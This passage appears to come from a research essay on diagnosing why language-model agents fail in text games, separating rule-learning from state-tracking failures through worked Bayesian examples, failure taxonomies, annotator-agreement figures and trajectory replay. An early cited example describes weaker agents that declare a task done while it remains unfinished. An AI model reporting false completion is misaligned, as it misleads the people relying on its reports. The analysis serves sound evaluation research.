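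Wang and colleagues describe weaker models that try to lift the spool alone, try again after an explicit error, and then declare the task done. They treat all of this as poor action grounding. In TALES's terms, the first attempt might be a fair test of an unknown limit. The second could be an inductive failure, a grounded failure or both, because the error message the agent ignored also revealed a rule. Declaring the task done is more clearly a grounded failure, since the spool is still on the bench.

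Jiang and colleagues use the word differently, to mean having the necessary information before acting and then acting consistently with it. They apply it to "write" actions, which change the environment, such as placing an order or deleting an email. An action is ready when the agent's history shows the available operations, the values to fill in and the constraints that apply, and the action contradicts none of these. They call a failure "incomplete" if the agent never gathered the information and "overlooked" if it had the information and acted against it.

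In their example of an incomplete failure, a user asks a shopping agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The cart already contains three other items from earlier browsing. The agent places the order without checking the cart, so it buys those too. The order conflicts with the cart's actual contents, but nothing the agent had read mentioned the extra items, so this is not a grounded failure under the definition that requires the agent to have had the evidence. The agent's mistake was failing to check, which is closer to a failure of strategy, like that of the bandit agents that stopped trying new buttons.

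Even the overlooked category doesn't match grounded failure exactly. Jiang and colleagues sorted failed ALFWorld runs with a program that assigns a run to this category if the agent saw the objects it needed but never picked one up. An agent might fail to pick one up because its hand was full and it had not learned that it could hold only one object. Cui and colleagues report that mistake as the most common result of agents failing to infer ALFWorld's hidden rules, so they treat it as an inductive failure.

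The symbol grounding problem in philosophy is the separate question of how symbols such as words can mean anything to a system that connects them only with other symbols. Song and colleagues use "grounding" in a related sense when they report the view that language models lack it because they learn from text alone, without acting in the physical and social world. A model that lacks grounding in that sense could still keep track of which room it is in during a text game, while a robot with cameras and hands could still reach for the place where a cup was before someone moved it.

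## Why one failed action can support both diagnoses

In the 2025 version of TALES, Cui and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with an agent that does not realize it has failed to pick something up. The agent may not have learned from its past actions how picking things up works in this game, which would be an inductive failure. Or it may not have understood the error message, which would be a grounded failure.

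ALFWorld makes inductive and grounded reasoning failures especially hard to tell apart, because it responds to every failed command with "Nothing happens" and lets the player hold only one object. The original ALFWorld also has images, which make up for the uninformative message, but TALES uses only the text.

### The knife and the apple

Suppose an agent has to put an apple in the fridge. Earlier in the run, it failed to take a plate while holding a cup, put the cup down, and then took the plate. It has since put the plate away and picked up a knife, and the game's output confirmed the pickup. A few steps later, it finds the apple and types "take apple". The game prints "Nothing happens", and the agent types "take apple" again.

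The history contains fairly good evidence for the one-object rule, from the episode with the plate, and clear evidence that the agent is holding the knife. Either kind of failure is therefore possible. At least four explanations lead to the same command:

| Explanation | Why the agent repeats the command | Next action | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It has not learned the rule | It knows it has the knife but sees no reason why that would matter | take apple | Inductive |
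| It believes its hand is empty | It knows the rule but thinks the rule doesn't apply now | take apple | Grounded |
| It misreads the message | It thinks the game did not register the command | take apple | Grounded |
| It knows the rule but doesn't apply it | It could say that the command will fail, but doesn't use this when choosing | take apple | Unclear, since it has all the information |

Misreading the message explains only the second attempt, so the agent must have made some other mistake to try the first time.

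To predict that "take apple" will fail, the agent must know both that a player with a full hand can't take anything and that its own hand is full. If the agent repeats the command, an observer can conclude that it didn't know the rule, didn't know its hand was full, or didn't use what it knew, but can't tell which.

Both labels correctly describe what the agent did. It acted as if it didn't know the rule, and its action didn't fit the current state. The labels conflict only when they are used to explain what caused the action.

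An agent might also misread "Nothing happens" as a success and walk to the fridge without the apple. This error is closer than repeating the command to the case that Cui and colleagues describe, but it is just as ambiguous. An agent can learn from experience that "Nothing happens" always signals a failed command in ALFWorld. The agent may have failed to learn this, or may have learned it and overlooked the message this time.

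Some agents also repeat a failed action because they no longer have a record of the failure. In *LAMB*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that replace their full history with a compact memory. One such system, PABU, keeps its memory as text. In ALFWorld, 20.06% of its actions were failed retries, meaning new attempts that did not address the cause of the earlier failure. They explain that such summaries usually record that the agent acted but often leave out whether the action failed, or why.

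They also tested whether a language model could use the memory to pick out an earlier observation from four candidates. With PABU's summaries, it was right 41.67% of the time immediately after the observation and 33.33% eight steps later, compared with 25% for guessing. With the full history, it was always right. The test used only 24 cases, but the gap between the summaries and the full history is large. If the agent's memory no longer records that an action failed, retrying it is neither an inductive nor a grounded failure as defined here, because the agent no longer has the evidence.

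### What an observer can learn from one action

Bayes' rule shows how far an action should change an observer's mind. Let G be the hypothesis that the agent knows the rule but wrongly believes its hand is empty, and let I be the hypothesis that it knows about the knife but not the rule. After the observer sees an action a, the odds are:

P(G | a) / P(I | a) = [P(a | G) / P(a | I)] × [P(G) / P(I)]

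The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, compares the action's probability under the two hypotheses. If another "take apple" has probability 0.9 under both, the ratio is 1 and the action doesn't help the observer tell which hypothesis is right.

Suppose the agent then types "inventory", a command that lists what the player is holding, and the list includes the knife. An agent that was wrong only about what it was holding will now probably put the knife down, while one that doesn't know the rule has little reason to. The table starts from even odds and uses probabilities invented for illustration.

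| What the agent does | Probability if only the state was mistaken | Probability if the rule was unknown | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the grounded diagnosis afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats "take apple" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Checks its inventory, then puts the knife down | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Checks its inventory, then does something else | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

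The result is sensitive to these numbers. An agent that doesn't know the rule might still put the knife down because it has no use for it. If the probability of that were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the likelihood ratio would fall to 2 and the probability of the grounded diagnosis would be only 0.67. The calculation also assumes that the agent was equally likely to check its inventory under both hypotheses. An agent confident that its hand is empty might see less reason to check, in which case the decision to check would count against the grounded diagnosis.

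Both hypotheses could also be true, since an agent might have lost track of the knife and also not know the rule. Checking the inventory would correct only its belief about the knife, so it would probably keep trying to take the apple. An observer would then have good evidence that it doesn't know the rule, but couldn't rule out that it had also lost track of the knife.

### Inferring the rules and the state together

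The agent's knowledge of the rule and its knowledge of the state are hard to separate in practice because the agent has to learn both from the same messages. The standard mathematical model of this problem is the Bayes-adaptive POMDP. In an ordinary POMDP, the agent knows the transition function T and has to infer the state s. In the Bayes-adaptive version, it has to infer both, and *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) describes the method as making the hidden model of the environment part of the state.

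*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey that credits the model to Ross and colleagues, defines a "hyper-state" (s, φ, ψ), where s is the physical state, φ summarizes what experience implies about how actions change the state, and ψ summarizes what it implies about which observations follow. Both φ and ψ can be thought of as tallies. If the agent could see the state, it would add one to the right tally after each action, for example to "taking with a full hand failed". Since it can't, it may not know whether to add to that tally or to "taking with an empty hand failed". Each possible explanation of what state the agent was in therefore comes with its own estimate of the rules.

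If we assume for simplicity that the agent already knows how observations depend on the state, its belief changes after each step as follows, where hₜ is the history up to step t:

P(sₜ₊₁, T | hₜ₊₁) ∝ P(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ) × Σ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, T) P(sₜ, T | hₜ)

The sum covers every state the agent might have been in, so each message changes the beliefs about T and the state together.

A small calculation shows how an error in one spreads to the other. Suppose "take apple" always fails if the one-object rule holds and the knife is in the agent's hand, and otherwise fails one time in ten, perhaps because of bad wording. The agent tries it and reads "Nothing happens". These are the beliefs of a perfect reasoner before and after the message, again with invented numbers:

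| What the agent is unsure about | Its other belief before the message | Its uncertain belief before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the one-object rule holds | 90% sure it is holding the knife | 50% | 90% |
| Whether the one-object rule holds | 99% sure it is not holding the knife | 50% | 52% |
| Whether it is holding the knife | 90% sure the rule holds | 50% | 90% |
| Whether it is holding the knife | 99% sure the rule does not hold | 50% | 52% |

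After a single failure, an agent that knows it is holding the knife becomes fairly confident that there is a carrying limit, while one that has lost track of the knife learns almost nothing from the same message. If the second agent breaks the rule again, an observer will think it failed to learn from clear evidence, although its original mistake was about the state. Conversely, an agent that is confident there is no limit can't use the failure to work out that its hand is full.

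Language models don't explicitly calculate probabilities like these, and some of their errors, such as copying a command from the history, don't come from inference. But the two kinds of error would still depend on each other even in an agent that reasoned perfectly.

In a transcript from *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025), an agent gets both inferences right. *ReflAct* prompts agents to describe their current state in relation to the goal before each action. One agent in ALFWorld had to cool some lettuce. While holding the lettuce at a countertop, it tried to cool it with the fridge and read "Nothing happens". It wrote that the action had failed because it needed to be at the fridge, went there, and succeeded with the same command. To explain the failure, it had to know where it was and infer a rule about where cooling works. The reply was the same as in the knife example, but the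 cause there was a full hand and here it was the agent's location. The agent confirmed its guess only by acting on it.

An agent should also track which beliefs depend on each other. Ding and colleagues describe a mug that is equally likely to be in a cabinet or a sink. If a system stores a separate 50% probability for each location and treats them as independent, it assigns a 25% probability to the mug being in both places and 25% to its being in neither.

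The same problem arises for a rule and a state. Suppose the agent starts with a 50% belief in the rule and a 50% belief that it is holding the knife, and this time it takes the apple. The success rules out only the case where both beliefs are true, leaving three combinations, each with a probability of one third. If the agent then learns that it was holding the knife, it should conclude that the rule is false. An agent that had stored only the two separate probabilities would still give the rule a probability of one third.

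A realistic game has too many states to keep a tally for each. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs*, reduce this problem by describing the state with separate variables and learning which ones affect which others. In a household game, the variables might include the player's location and what is in the player's hand. The one-object rule would then link what is in the hand to whether taking an object succeeds. Their method can learn these links and their strengths while approximating a joint belief about the state and the model. Even an agent designed to represent rules and state explicitly still has to infer them together.

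### When one failure causes another

A wrong belief about one thing affects what the agent learns about another, so a single mistake can produce a series of failures with different labels. Kim and colleagues describe an agent in ScienceWorld that had to boil some lead. The agent found the lead in the workshop and should have carried it to the foundry, but it wrongly assumed it was already holding the lead and planned its next action on that assumption.

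Writing out its reasoning may make an agent more committed to such a belief. Kim and colleagues measured the entropy of Llama 3.1 8B's choices in 134 ALFWorld tasks. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many actions and low when it concentrates on one. The average entropy was 1.23 without written reasoning and 0.30 with it. In an example with a microwave, inserting an incorrect thought made inappropriate actions more likely. These agents also kept their earlier reasoning in the history, so a false statement could continue to influence them.

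An invented continuation of the lead task shows what this does to the labels. The agent has just found the lead.

| Step | What happens | Label if an observer considers the step alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | The agent words a pick-up command badly and gets an error | None, since it had not used the command before |
| 11 | It leaves the workshop without trying again | Grounded: it ignores the latest feedback |
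| 14 | In the foundry, it tries to put the lead in the furnace and gets an error | Grounded: it is wrong about what it is holding |
| 15–34 | It repeats the command and gets the same error each time | Inductive: it doesn't learn from repeated failures |

An observer who counts every step in this run would find two grounded failures and twenty inductive ones, while an observer who counts only the earliest failure would find one grounded failure. Someone who looked only at the end of the transcript would see a loop and diagnose an inductive failure.

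Even the label for step 11 is disputable, because Cui and colleagues called this kind of mistake inductive in 2025. Their 2026 revision includes a mock game in which an agent fails to account for feedback and then chooses a poor action. They label the first mistake a Rule Learning failure in the caption.

A growing body of work on failure attribution tries to find the step at which a run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, and defined a "decisive error" as one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. For a single agent, the definition is:

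Δₜ(τ) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0; otherwise Δₜ(τ) = 0

Here τ is the original trajectory, τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the trajectory with the mistake at step t corrected, and Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. If several steps qualify, the definition selects the earliest. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also aims to find the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure.

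In the lead example, step 11 is decisive if staying to retry the pick-up would have led to success. But the agent could also have recovered at step 14, or at almost any step in the loop, by going back to the workshop. All these steps meet the definition as long as enough steps remain to finish the task. The same is true of ALFWorld, which has no states that make the task impossible. In such environments, the step labelled decisive depends mostly on the rule of choosing the earliest one, and that rule can select a first repeat that was reasonable to try.

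*DeFA* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a correct alternative was feasible at a step and whether taking it would have rescued the run. If several steps qualify, it compares how directly each explains the failure. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent used it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. DeFA selected step 16, which matched the human annotation. The decisive error therefore came after the first step in the chain but before the wrong answer appeared. *FALAT* (2026) also traces how steps depend on one another, then checks the steps around the one it selected to avoid settling too early on an error that looks plausible but isn't decisive.

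Finding the decisive step remains difficult. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that even frontier models located it poorly when tested with Who&When's original methods. Human labels aren't fully reliable either. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes them as costly and often ambiguous, since identifying the step can take considerable expertise.

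More basically, knowing which step was decisive isn't enough to identify the kind of failure. In the knife example, replacing the second "take apple" with "put down knife" would rescue the run whether the agent had forgotten the knife or never learned the rule. To separate these causes, an experimenter has to change what the agent believes and then let it choose its own action.

Kim and colleagues did something close to this in the lead task. They kept the history but replaced the agent's thought with a statement of its current state and goal, and the agent then succeeded. That suggests the agent was wrong about the state, but the statement also reminded it of the goal, so either part could explain the success.

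The earliest mistake that an agent failed to correct is probably the most useful one to label for repairing the agent, with later failures recorded as its consequences. In the example with the lead, teaching the agent not to repeat commands might end the loop, but the agent would still not be holding the lead. The loop's length is still worth recording separately because it shows how badly the agent recovers. Cui and colleagues found that models could sometimes correct a mistake that caused an immediate error, but often could not trace a later error back to its source.

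### Would richer feedback or a longer run settle it?

"Nothing happens" is arguably a bad error message. If ALFWorld instead returned "You can't take the apple because you are holding the knife and can carry only one object," that would rule out several explanations for the failed command, such as bad wording or the agent being in the wrong place. It would also rule out the excuse that the agent had too little evidence.

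But the message contains both the rule and the state. If the agent then puts the knife down, the observer can't tell which of the two it needed. If it repeats the command, it has failed to use explicit feedback, but the observer still can't tell whether it misread the message, did not learn from it, or did not apply it. The observer would learn more about the agent from a message that mentioned only the rule or only the knife, though such a message would help a player less.

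ScienceWorld's error messages are more specific than ALFWorld's, yet Cui and colleagues found in 2025 that the most common inductive failure in ScienceWorld was ignoring feedback. ScienceWorld is also a larger and more complex environment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the messages. It does show that agents can ignore informative messages too, and an observer can't learn from a better message why an agent ignored it.

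A longer trajectory helps reveal the cause only if the agent does something that the competing explanations predict differently. If a repeat has probability 0.9 under both, the likelihood ratio after 36 repeats is still 1. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.85, 36 repeats would turn even odds into about 8 to 1, but only if the observer knew those probabilities precisely and the repeats were independent. Gumaan's experiments make independence doubtful, at least for small models, because each failed command in the history made another repeat more likely.

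A longer run is more useful if it contains new situations. Suppose the agent later picks up a cup and immediately needs a plate. If its earlier problem was losing track of what it held, it should do better now, because the message about the cup is right above its next command. If it doesn't know the rule, it should make the same mistake however recently it picked up the cup. Three independent episodes that each favored the same diagnosis by 3 to 1 would together favor it by 27 to 1.

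The agent can also learn during the run. If it puts the cup down before reaching for the plate, it may have known the rule all along, or it may have worked it out from its trouble with the apple.

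## Labelling failures by reading transcripts and the agent's reasoning

The most direct way to classify an agent's failures is to read its transcript and label each bad action. Cui and colleagues did this for four Claude models that had each played the same seven difficult games. They read all 28 logs and labelled every action that showed a reasoning failure, using the four skill names from 2025.

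### The labelling criteria

| Label | What the labellers mainly looked for | Published example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | Failed navigation, backtracking or searching of rooms | "go kitchen", typed in a workshop that opens only onto a hallway |
| Deductive | Using things with no reasonable link to the goal, or failing to solve a puzzle | Looking for lead in a kitchen freezer |
| Inductive | Repeating an action that drew negative feedback in a nearly identical state | Praying 36 times |
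| Grounded | Trying to use something that no observation or feedback had mentioned | Trying to take a red wire that was in another room |

To apply the inductive criterion, a labeller looks for an earlier attempt at the same action, checks that the game's reply was negative, and compares the game states at the two attempts. If the state has changed in an important way, the repeat does not count as a failure, unless the parser had rejected the command.

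The grounded criterion is more mechanical because the labeller only has to search the earlier text for the object. But the two criteria can overlap. If an agent twice tries to take a key that the game has never mentioned, the second attempt meets both criteria, and Cui and colleagues don't say which label takes priority.

In the case of the knife and the apple, the criteria classify the agent's second "take apple" as an inductive failure by convention, because it repeats an action that has just failed in the same state. The label is the same whether the agent never learned that it can hold only one object, forgot it was holding the knife, or misread the message. Two labellers could therefore agree on every such case without knowing the cause of any of them.

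### Examples that do not fit the criteria

The prayers and the red wire don't strictly meet the criteria they illustrate, because the game never rejected a prayer and had mentioned the wire. The deductive criterion, read literally, fits both better, because a wire has no obvious use in heating lead and working out what the game means by "pray enough" is a puzzle.

Cui and colleagues allowed for exceptions by writing that inductive failures consisted "mostly" of repeated actions. They also explain their reasoning in comments on the examples, objecting to the wire because the agent had moved away from it and to the prayers because a reasonable player would have given up. Both judgments are sensible, but someone with only the written criteria would probably not reproduce them.

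Widening the grounded criterion to include things that are no longer present would cover the red wire and, arguably, the spatial example, "go kitchen". The prayers would need a different change, such as counting a long lack of progress as negative feedback. Labellers would then have to decide how long the lack of progress must last to count.

### What the counts show

The table gives the total number of labelled failures across the seven games, which is seven times the published average. The last column gives each model's score on all of TALES.

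| Model | Spatial | Deductive | Inductive | Grounded | All failures | TALES score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 9 | 9 | 15 | 7 | 40 | 52.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not thinking | 6 | 25 | 38 | 7 | 76 | 52.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 | 10 | 66 | 6 | 90 | 50.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27 | 50 | 177 | 20 | 274 | 39.6 |

Inductive failures make up 62% of the total and grounded failures 8%. This doesn't mean that the models were much better at tracking their situation than at learning rules. The grounded criterion covers only invented objects, so many actions that conflict with the current state get another label or none. The inductive count grows with every step of a loop, so the 36 prayers alone would account for about a fifth of Claude 3.5 Haiku's 177 inductive failures.

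*Aegis* (2025), an analysis of 142 failed runs, counts only the first unsuccessful subtask in a run as a failure. It excludes errors that the agent corrects and that don't affect the outcome. Under that rule, the prayers would count at most once, and a brief mistake like reaching for the wire usually wouldn't count.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about half as many failures when it reasoned before acting. Its inductive failures fell from 38 to 15, while its grounded failures stayed at 7. This doesn't establish that reasoning helps a model learn rules but not track its situation, because each model has only one log per game. A single loop of about twenty steps could produce the whole difference in inductive failures, and seven grounded failures are too few to reveal a moderate change.

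Thinking raised the model's overall TALES score by only 0.4 points. Cui and colleagues saw the model show one competency in its reasoning while failing at another in the same step. For example, a model might describe its position correctly but overlook a rule, and better reasoning about only one of these would not be enough to correct the action.

### Where other taxonomies draw the line

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use quite different categories of agent failure in *BenchTrace*, for which they annotated 1,821 recorded episodes from six environments, including Jericho, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. For Jericho, they define a "loop" as repeating the same action in the same room during a stretch without progress, and class it as a strategy failure. They define "feedback blindness" as repeating an action after negative feedback, and class it as an operation failure, meaning an error at a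 single step.

A repeated "take apple" can count as both a loop and feedback blindness, whereas the prayers are only a loop. The definition of feedback blindness is almost the same as Cui and colleagues' criterion for an inductive failure, but the name suggests an agent that doesn't take in the message in front of it, which would be a grounded failure.

*Improving Retrospective Language Agents via Joint Policy Gradient Optimization* (2025) sorts failures in ALFWorld into two groups, hallucination and inefficient planning. Hallucination covers agents that try to pick up absent items or think they are holding imaginary ones. Inefficient planning covers both plans that lack common sense and misjudged feedback, so misreading the feedback "Nothing happens" counts as a planning failure.

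*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) classifies missing and wrong context as reasoning failures, but groups repeated steps under control flow with stopping too early or too late. The label can affect how developers fix repeated steps. They might add a loop detector outside the model if the failure is labelled "control flow", but try to improve how the model learns if it is labelled "inductive".

| Taxonomy | Repeating a failed command | Acting on a false picture of the state |
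| --- | --- | --- |
| Cui and colleagues, 2025 labels | Inductive | Grounded or spatial |
| Huang and colleagues, for Jericho | Strategy or operation | Probably operation |
| *Improving Retrospective Language Agents via Joint Policy Gradient Optimization* | Planning | Hallucination |
| *Diagnosing with Insights* | Control flow | Reasoning |

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a widely used scheme, has 14 failure types. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied it to 310 runs in which agents diagnosed faults in computer systems. MAST lists step repetition as a system design problem, but it appeared in over 90% of the successful runs by Kimi-K2, an open-weight model. Repetition is often useful in this work because an engineer may query the same measurement several times to see whether a repair has worked.

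*TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the distinction between rules and state. It sorts failures in about 10,000 trajectories, some from ALFWorld, into problems with actions and plans, with monitoring, and with evaluating outcomes, then links each type to skills such as state-tracking and self-correction. State-tracking resembles Situated Awareness, and self-correction overlaps with Rule Learning. But an agent that repeats "take apple" could lack either skill, so linking the failure to a skill has the same ambiguity as labelling it.

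Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tried to combine such schemes. They collected more than sixty named error categories from 27 papers and merged them into six clusters, mostly by the stage at which an agent goes wrong. Repeated tool calls appear in two clusters, as a tool-use error and as a symptom of long tasks. Albayaydh and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that separate research teams arrived at overlapping categories, but they accept that another team might draw the boundaries differently. There is little such agreement on how to separate inductive from grounded failures.

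Some researchers avoid having to choose a single label by allowing several for one run. *OdysseyArena* (2026) reports a manual analysis of 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Limited exploration contributed to 38 of them, memory problems to 27, repeating invalid actions despite negative feedback to 13, and poor planning to 2. These add up to 80, or about 1.7 labels per run. An agent that forgets the evidence against an action and then repeats the action can receive both the memory label and the repetition label. However, the totals don't show which problem came first.

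### How often labellers agree

If two people label the same transcripts independently, the simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which they choose the same label. That share can be high by luck when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

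Suppose two people label 100 failures, and each calls 90 of them inductive and 10 grounded. They would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases by chance. If they actually agree on 86%, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. In that case, both chose "grounded" for only 3 failures and they disagreed about 14. The Claude logs have roughly the same imbalance between the two labels, so a high percentage of agreement there would be equally weak evidence that the labels are reliable.

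Cui and colleagues give no agreement figure in their description of the labelling. They acknowledge that their familiarity with the games may have influenced their analysis, and call for broader annotation.

The closest published figures come from Huang and colleagues, who had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash annotate every episode. The table compares the two models' labels and shows how well OpenAI's GPT-4.1 diagnosed the same failures.

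| Environment | Kappa between the two AI annotators | GPT-4.1 chose the reference label | GPT-4.1's description score (maximum 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jericho | 0.297 | 43.8% | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld | 0.403 | 46.8% | 0.793 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.525 | 69.5% | 0.755 |

These kappas are low given that both annotators started from the same draft, produced by a simple program. The calculation also leaves out disagreements about whether and where the agent failed, because it includes only failures that both models had marked as important and located at roughly the same steps. Huang and colleagues attribute the low figure for Jericho to its more complex categories. The number of categories can't be the reason, because ScienceWorld has more than twice as many. A human expert settled the conflicts over important failures to produce the reference labels.

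The last two columns show how GPT-4.1 did when it was given the steps to examine and had to choose a label and describe in one sentence what went wrong. On Jericho and ALFWorld it chose the reference label less than half the time, but its descriptions scored well. It seems that a model can often describe what an agent did wrong without choosing the same category as the annotators. However, the description score is more lenient because it gives half credit for a partial match, and the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the original annotators. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and newer ones may do better.

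People disagree as well. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether conversations between agents were "grounded" and reached 0.398 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two people. This shows that the label "grounded" isn't self-explanatory even to experts. However, the paper uses the word to mean that agents confirm information with each other, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on TALES's category.

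MAST's annotators agreed much more closely, with a kappa of 0.88 according to Albayaydh and colleagues. Its developers refined the categories through repeated agreement studies, which gave them a chance to fix definitions that people read differently. Many of the categories also describe visible behavior, such as repeating a step or stopping too early, which people can agree on without agreeing on its cause.

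Automated judges have similar trouble identifying causes. *MAESTRO* (2026) describes an agent that responded to a question about an Indian politician by saying that its tools could not determine the person's country. One judge model classified this as giving no answer and another as getting a fact wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that human experts disagreed substantially about which step caused a failure, and that repeated answers from a single model varied in much the same way. This similarity suggests that at least some of the disagreement comes from the transcripts themselves.

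One sensible response is to let labellers leave a case undecided. *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a category for runs in which several possible causes "cannot be separated reliably". Another is to make labellers cite their evidence. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a model summarizes what went wrong, citing specific steps, and then justifies each label it proposes. Someone who doubts a label can then check the cited steps.

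### Whether the agent's reasoning settles the label

An agent's written reasoning can provide evidence that its actions alone don't. If the agent with the knife writes, "My hands are free, so I'll take the apple," it has stated a false belief about the world state and acted on it. If it writes, "I have the knife, and now I'll take the apple as well," it knows the state but is apparently unaware of the rule. A labeller would have good reason to call the first failure grounded and the second inductive.

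Real traces are often less clear. In 2025, Cui and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning often relied on outdated facts about the game and drew no lesson from repeated attempts. The first finding points to grounded failures and the second to inductive ones, sometimes perhaps in the same step. The second finding is hard to interpret because the model could not read its reasoning from earlier steps. A trace can also leave out a rule the model knows, just as a person reaching for a cup doesn't usually mention gravity.

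Outsiders can't read the reasoning of most of the strongest models. Cui and colleagues note that most closed models with a thinking mode hide their traces. When o3 played 1,000 steps of *Zork I*, it used up to 5,000 tokens of reasoning on a single step, compared with at most 700 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The longest stretches didn't come at obviously important moments, and nobody outside OpenAI could check what they contained. GPT-6 Astra's remark that it knew the classic walkthrough comes from a summary of its reasoning, which can omit details a labeller needs.

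Cui and colleagues therefore measured the effects of thinking by looking at what the models did. Models with thinking made progress in the last 25 steps of 33.6% of their Jericho runs, compared with 19.5% for models without it. When models with thinking tried something new, it led to a new situation 76.5% of the time, compared with 65.8% for models without it. Models with thinking thus explored more productively late in a game, but we can't tell from these measurements what a model believed when it made a particular mistake.

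Even a complete trace might not show the real cause of an action. Sebin and colleagues found a mismatch between reasoning and action, one of MAST's categories, in 92% of Kimi-K2's failed runs and 94% of those by GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, but in only 31% of those by Gemini 3 Flash. Kimi-K2 often identified the correct next step and then issued a redundant or irrelevant command. A labeller would think the agent understood the situation after reading only its reasoning, but not after reading only its commands.

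These percentages count runs with at least one mismatch, and a long run has many chances to include one, so they don't mean that the models usually ignored their own reasoning. Sebin and colleagues also say that mismatches often occur without deciding the outcome.

Kim and colleagues inserted an incorrect thought and showed that written reasoning influences actions. But the reasoning doesn't always fully explain them, since the model that Okcu and colleagues studied sometimes switched to a worse move without becoming confused about its surroundings.

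A trace is most useful when it contains a specific false belief and the action follows from that belief. If the trace is correct and the action contradicts it, neither label fits the failure well, because the agent apparently had the information and didn't use it. If the trace contains nothing about the rule or the state, the labeller has to judge from the action alone.

### Asking the agent during the task

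A researcher could also stop the agent and ask what it believes. Endsley developed a method of this kind for human operators, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. Experimenters freeze a simulator at random moments, blank the displays, and ask the operator questions such as where the other aircraft are. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. The method doesn't rely on what operators happen to say aloud or what they remember after the flight.

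For the agent with the knife, two questions would separate most of the possibilities. The experimenter would ask them just before the agent's next action:

| What the agent says it is holding | What it says about carrying objects | Diagnosis if it then types "take apple" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | It can carry one object | Grounded |
| A knife | It can carry several objects | Inductive |
| Nothing | It can carry several objects | Both |
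| A knife | It can carry one object | It has the information but doesn't use it |

Asking only whether "take apple" will work is less informative. An agent that wrongly answers yes could be mistaken about either the rule or its hand.

Asking an agent questions can change the behaviour being studied. If the agent says it is holding a knife and the exchange stays in its history, the answer reminds it of a fact it may have overlooked. It might then put the knife down, and the failure would disappear before anyone could diagnose it. Similarly, a pilot who is asked about altitude may watch the altimeter more closely for the rest of the flight.

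With a language model, an experimenter can avoid this by asking the question in a copy of the run and letting the original continue without it. TALES already has much of what this requires, because it can replay a recorded trajectory and hand control back to the model at the last step, which Cui and colleagues use to extend runs. Each question should have its own copy, so that the answer about the knife can't affect the answer about the rule. If the experimenters discard the model's reasoning after every step, as they did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the copy reads the same history as the original agent.

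Even with copying, a question can hint at its answer. "How many objects can you carry at once?" suggests that there is a limit, and a model that had never considered one might guess correctly. An open question such as "What have you learned about picking things up?" reveals less, but the agent may leave out a rule it knows. Experimenters could also ask about plausible rules that are false in the game. An agent that agrees with those too is probably guessing.

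A more basic difficulty is that researchers can't hide the transcript from a model the way they can blank a pilot's display, because removing it would remove nearly everything the model knows about the game. Pilots have to answer from memory, while a model asked what it is holding can search the whole transcript and find the message about the knife. A correct answer therefore shows only that the model can find the fact when a question directs it there, not that it used the fact when choosing its action. A wrong answer is stronger evidence of a mistaken belief, because the model got the fact wrong even when the question directed it to look.

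Asking the agent afterwards is easier but less reliable. Huang and colleagues gave two models the full record of a failed episode, including the final score, and asked whether, where and why the agent had failed. Both models detected that something was wrong in about 94% of episodes, but gave a fully correct account in fewer than 30%. An agent explaining its own finished run would also have hindsight, so it might describe a mistake it has since recognised instead of what it believed at the time.

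## Detecting the two failures automatically by replaying trajectories

Cui and colleagues labelled 28 logs by hand but released 47,022. To compare models on that scale, they wrote two programs for the 2026 version of TALES. One detects Rule Learning failures, which correspond to inductive failures, and the other detects Situated Awareness failures, which correspond to grounded ones.

A saved trajectory contains the agent's commands and the game's replies, but not the true state of the game. To recover the state, a program restarts the game with the same random seed and enters the recorded commands one by one. After each command, it can read from the simulator where the player is and which objects exist. The replay takes place after the run, so the agent never has this information while it plays.

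### How the two detectors work

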